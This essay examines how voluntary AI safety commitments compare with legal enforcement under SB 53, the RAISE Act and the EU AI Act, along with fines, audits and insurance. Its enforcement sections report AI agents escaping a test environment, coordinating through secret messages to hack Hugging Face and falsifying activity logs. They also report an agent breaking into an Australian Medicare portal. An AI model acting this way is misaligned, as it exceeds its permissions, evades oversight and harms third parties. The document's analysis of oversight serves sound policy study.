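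The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund supported SB 1047, organised a much harsher statement in November 2026. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably didn't all sign for the same reason. The number of signatures also doesn't settle whether pausing alone would help.

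The physicist Max Tegmark signed the statement, and he also chairs the Future of Life Institute, which ranked Anthropic first. The two judgments are compatible, because the most careful company may still not be careful enough. In the institute's release, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

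### Promises that companies never made

Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. They haven't broken a promise, but their models can cause the same harm as anyone else's. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Even the companies that promise the most leave gaps in their commitments. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that outside evaluators can publish their findings without interference. Companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, but this doesn't cover earlier use by their own staff. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside testing finished only after a model was in broad internal use. This broke no promise, but a model that could help steal data or sabotage research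 might do so inside the company before it is released.

OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. By then SB 53 already required it to report critical safety incidents to California, so the law was stricter on this point than OpenAI's own written rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause in frontier development if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and in a way that others could verify. They haven't defined what should start or end a pause or who should decide, and no company has promised to stop first.

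### What can an invited reviewer find?

Scorecards rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. Outside reviewers can see more if a company gives them access, and Anthropic's revised policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published one in October 2026. The *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low.

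METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

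The review also covered examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A study that scored only published documents would have rated Anthropic too highly here, whereas Wang and colleagues worried mainly about underrating companies that keep good practices private.

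Anthropic deserves some credit for giving critics access to unflattering material. They published their criticism, while companies that allow no such review avoid the bad publicity. Comparing companies by their number of known faults would therefore penalize the most open ones. But METR could only report what it found, not make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay a model. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the public also has no right to another review next year.

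### Practices that spread, and promises that became law

Voluntary commitments have changed what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the Seoul commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some smaller companies had gone further than the leaders on particular points. For example, G42 promised yearly outside audits, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills.

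Labelling AI-made images and sound also spread, although no general law in the United States required it. In Wang and colleagues' study, the eight companies that made image or audio models scored an average of 84% on labelling, and six of them helped run the body that sets the technical standard. Labels are cheap and only useful if companies share a format, so a company gains little by refusing to take part. But protecting model weights from a determined government spy is expensive, and customers can't see whether a company has done it.

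Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, attacks and worrying capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that they had done so, but it didn't say which companies had shared what. Public grading may encourage openness too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in late 2025. However, xAI didn't answer the next one.

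Companies have sometimes been more careful than their promises required. After dropping its commitment to pause alone, Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. It later released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. This is good evidence that Anthropic's caution didn't depend entirely on the old commitment, but weaker evidence about what the company would do if a competitor were about to release an equally capable model.

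It is hard to say how much of this progress was voluntary. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, while the EU was preparing its code of practice and California was debating SB 53. The Future of Life Institute notes that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The companies may have wanted to improve their safety practices anyway, but they also had to prepare for legal requirements.

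SB 53 made part of the Seoul promise law by requiring large developers to publish a framework. They could accept this more easily because most of them already had one. Illinois goes further than the companies' own promises by requiring audits, which most of the 12 frameworks did not include.

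## What does legal enforcement add, and what does it cost?

The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were apparently trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Around 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI decided what they could look at. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

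California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general, not the company, chooses the questions in a subpoena, though the company can challenge it in court.

### What changes when a promise becomes a duty?

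Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. It requires that outsiders can observe what an organisation does, and that a competent body can make the organisation explain itself and impose consequences on it. A voluntary safety framework lets outsiders observe only what the company chooses to publish, and nobody can demand an explanation or punish a breach. Rost thinks the FDA's regulation of medical devices meets all of these requirements.

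SB 53 makes some false statements punishable, with an exception that the legislature added late. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the exception covers statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also lets a company's lawyers argue that a false statement qualifies.

A law also binds competitors, so a careful developer loses less business to a careless one. No company can exempt itself from the law, either. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not by publishing a new version of its policy, but only legislators or a court can release a developer from SB 53. A large developer can still weaken its safety framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI published no clear justification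 when they made their frameworks vaguer in 2025, before the law applied.

Most of these duties began as voluntary practices. The EU column below covers models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

| Voluntary practice | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Developers must assess and reduce severe risks; those that sign the code of practice give regulators a framework |
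| Publishing a model card | Transparency report with each new model | Technical documents for regulators on request, and information for businesses building on the model |
| Testing by outsiders | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators | Developers must test their models; the code asks for outside evaluators in most cases |
| Protecting model weights | Large developers must describe their security | Developers must have adequate security |
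| Sharing information about incidents | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. The Act has no revenue test, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but it has the same duties under the Act as the companies that signed and must show another way that it meets them.

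These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and make the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. It has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

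### What has California enforced so far?

The first dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework, which the law now required it to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model in that category, without those safeguards.

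OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. It is hard to prove that a company broke a rule if it wrote the rule itself and then explained what the rule meant when releasing a product. But before SB 53, OpenAI could have ignored the complaint without legal risk.

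The Hugging Face hack exposed a bigger gap in SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. The committee's analysis of the bill helps explain why. Late changes narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, so losing control of a model generally counts only if somebody is hurt.

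The only other way the hack could have been reportable under the law was as a near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their activity logs, which seems to meet the first condition, but the state evidently thought the hack didn't qualify. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. He may be right, since that bill's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, but it also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm.

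Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework, but they can't see its summaries of internal risks, which go to the state confidentially. The state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. No fines under SB 53 are publicly known.

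Other states have investigated OpenAI without a frontier AI law. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. A coalition of states had already written to OpenAI, saying that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta's office hasn't said that its own investigation is under SB 53. This supports a16z's claim that existing law already reaches AI companies. But the attorneys general could start investigating only because OpenAI had revealed the hack, which no state law required.

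New York has no enforcement record yet because the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services, which will house the new oversight office, already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. That experience should help with enforcing reporting deadlines, but it won't help with incidents that fall outside the amended Act's definitions, which closely follow California's.

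### Could the fines deter a large developer?

The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The state laws set fixed maximums. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million shortly before passing SB 53. The table compares the maximum fine for a single violation with the revenue of a hypothetical company and of Alphabet, which earned about $350 billion in 2024.

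| Law | Maximum for one violation | Company with $20 billion in revenue | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005%, or 26 minutes of revenue | 0.0003%, or 90 seconds |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.015%, or 79 minutes | 0.0009%, or four and a half minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of revenue | $600 million, or 11 days | $10.5 billion, or 11 days |

In the earlier example of two competing developers, a company gained $25 million by dropping its safeguards, so the expected penalty has to exceed that sum to deter it. California's fine wouldn't be enough even if the state were certain to find out, unless a court counted the conduct as more than 25 violations. Under the EU's rules, the $20 billion company would risk $600 million, so a 5% chance of detection would be enough. But regulators rarely impose the largest fine allowed. If the Commission usually fined companies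 a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to be above 42%.

California's fine is large enough to make companies meet SB 53's cheapest requirements. Even Rinehart's highest estimate of the paperwork's cost, $562,000 in the first year, is well below the fine, and anyone can notice a missing framework, so a company would lose money by not publishing one. SB 53's fines are therefore a reasonable way to make companies produce documents, but a poor way to make them run an expensive test that outsiders can't observe.

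Breaking the law can also cost a company more than the fine. An investigation takes up executives' time, and a finding against the company may frighten its customers or help people who sue it. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but they depend on publicity and are hard to predict.

### What would a reporting duty have changed in Australia?

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

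| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
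| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information. It apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on September 28, 2026. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have told government officials directly (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

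Probably no law specifically required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. California read SB 53 as not applying because nobody was hurt, and the RAISE Act wasn't in force. The EU's code of practice asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, but those reports go to European regulators, and it is unclear whether the code covers an unreleased model acting in Australia. Australia's data breach law concerns personal information and puts the duty to report on the organisation holding it, which was Services Australia, and Services Australia didn't know about the breach.

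Australia already had laws relevant to the hacking itself. The law firm Sparke Helmore examines how criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI model gains unauthorised access to data. White also quotes Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, who complained that AI companies asking for new regulation had largely ignored the cybersecurity rules that already applied to them. But laws against breaking into computers don't usually require the intruder to warn the owner.

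If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report 26 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, during which OpenAI apparently hadn't found the breach. Either report would also have gone to a US state government, which might not have told the Australian government.

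*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal that would address part of this problem. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so the Medicare breach would probably have qualified. However, OpenAI's definition is narrow and might exclude a model that sabotaged its own developer's systems. To protect the victims of a breach, the law would also have to require the developer to notify them.

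Even a clear duty to report doesn't guarantee speed, so a deadline also needs someone to check it and a reason to meet it. Government auditors found that Services Australia reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### Pressure without a statute

In June 2026, the US government went further than any state has, without a law on frontier AI. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6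 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Export controls let the department require a licence before a technology reaches foreigners. Nearly every large AI developer has foreign customers and employees, so it can't easily comply by serving only Americans. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

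One great advantage of the arrangement is speed. If officials learn that a model can help build a biological weapon, an order to withdraw it may prevent a disaster, while a subpoena and a $1 million fine would be useless. Officials may also have evidence they can't publish because it is classified.

But companies can't plan for a test they haven't seen. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The export-control statute also exempts most decisions from the usual public comment requirements and ordinary court review. A developer on bad terms with the administration therefore can't easily tell whether officials are treating it the same as its competitors, and a well-connected developer has an advantage unrelated to safety.

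These objections should trouble opponents of regulation most. Perault warned that a few large companies would come to shape a government benchmark, and they could do so more easily in private. In 2024 a16z's founders feared that the government would decide which AI companies could operate. An unpublished framework backed by export controls is much closer to that than SB 53 is.

A statute could keep the power to act quickly and limit its abuse. It could publish the test, set a deadline for the decision, and require written reasons. Stan reported that the Senate draft would at least let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

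### Auditors, legal protection and insurance

Legislators can leave part of the work to private organisations through several arrangements that fall between a fine for a missing document and a power to block releases.

Requiring a developer to follow its own safety framework is the least burdensome form of legal enforcement, because the developer knows its systems and the state doesn't have to write a technical code. But a regulator can enforce every precise promise, so developers have a reason to make vague ones. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's lawyers have an obvious reason to want "will" changed to "may" in the company's framework. Senator Gounardes has proposed minimum standards in New York for what a framework contains, which would limit how vague a company could be.

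Private auditors can look at what a company does as well as what it publishes. Illinois already requires audits, and legislators in California want to place independent auditors inside AI developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB* (2026), a supporter's reading of the bills introduced on December 7, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorses Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 as a way to bring SB 53 closer to what he thinks it should have been. He also endorses SB 27, a far stricter bill that would limit the computing power developers use for AI research. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

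An audit firm has a financial reason to go easy on a developer that chooses and pays it. Suppose a developer pays a firm $2 million a year and both expect the contract to last five years. An honest but damaging report could cost the firm $10 million in fees. The threat of losing its licence has to outweigh that loss, so the state must sometimes check auditors' work. Or the state could choose the auditor and charge the developer, so that the developer couldn't replace a firm that found fault. The law must also specify what the auditor is judging. A developer that promised very little can pass an audit that only compares its conduct with its own framework.

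Another option is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets an approved standard. Suppose a developer's product causes an average of $10 million of harm a year, and the developer has to pay for all of it. Meeting the standard would cost $4 million and halve the harm. With full legal protection, the developer saves $6 million, and the total cost of harm and precautions falls from $10 million to $9 million. But the victims now bear $5 million of harm without compensation, and the developer has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. A weaker version largely avoids these problems by treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim can try to rebut.

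Compulsory insurance encourages companies to adopt safeguards by lowering their premiums when they do. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and safeguards costing $50 million would cut that chance to 0.2%. If insurers charge one and a half times the loss they expect and the law requires $1 billion of cover, the safeguards reduce the premium from $15 million to $3 million. The $12 million saving is less than the safeguards cost, so the company doesn't buy them. If the law instead requires $20 billion of cover, the premium falls from $300 million to $60 million, and the saving far exceeds the cost of the safeguards. The break-even point is about $4.2 billion of cover.

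A low insurance requirement would therefore look reassuring but change little. The calculation also assumes that the insurer can see the safeguards and knows how much they help. Unlike car insurers, who can learn from millions of accidents, insurers of frontier models have almost no relevant losses to study, so they would need the same incident reports and tests that a regulator needs.

### Paperwork, expertise and candour

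SB 53 makes large developers summarise their internal risk assessments every three months, even when nothing has changed. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this could become a formality unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses the summaries and uses them. The objection is fair, and more serious than the cost of writing the summaries, because companies soon stop writing useful reports if nobody reads them.

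The law's defenders expect the filings to inform later policy. A study published by the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi 2026, in *Trust but Verify*) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Several of the experts behind Newsom's 2025 report helped write the study, so it was likely to favour SB 53's approach, but they too want California to strengthen outside evaluation and get fuller information about serious incidents.

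Legal enforcement requires people who understand frontier models, and there aren't many. The Office of Emergency Services spends most of its time on wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Bonta said in February that his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The state and the AI companies recruit from the same small field. One contributor to the Carnegie study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers now works for OpenAI. A state can hire specialists, but the companies it regulates can usually pay them more.

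A shortage of expert officials is a reason to keep the first legal duties simple, but a weaker reason to impose no duties, because inexperienced officials can still enforce a deadline or notice that a document is missing. Blocking a release takes far better judgment, and a mistake does more harm.

Enforcement may also make companies less candid. OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face hack, and within about two months it received subpoenas from Alabama and California. The next company to discover something similar may ask its lawyers before it tells anyone. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, but before the subpoenas. OpenAI publicly apologized to Australia after Alabama's subpoena, but Australian officials already knew about the breach by then.

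American aviation authorities reduce this problem by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, while still punishing deliberate violations. A frontier AI law could similarly punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by exempting incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from competitors and journalists.

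Whistleblowers can give the state information that a company withholds. California's legislature weakened this source of information when it removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill. AI developers often hire contractors to test their models, and these testers may be the first to see something the company would prefer not to report.
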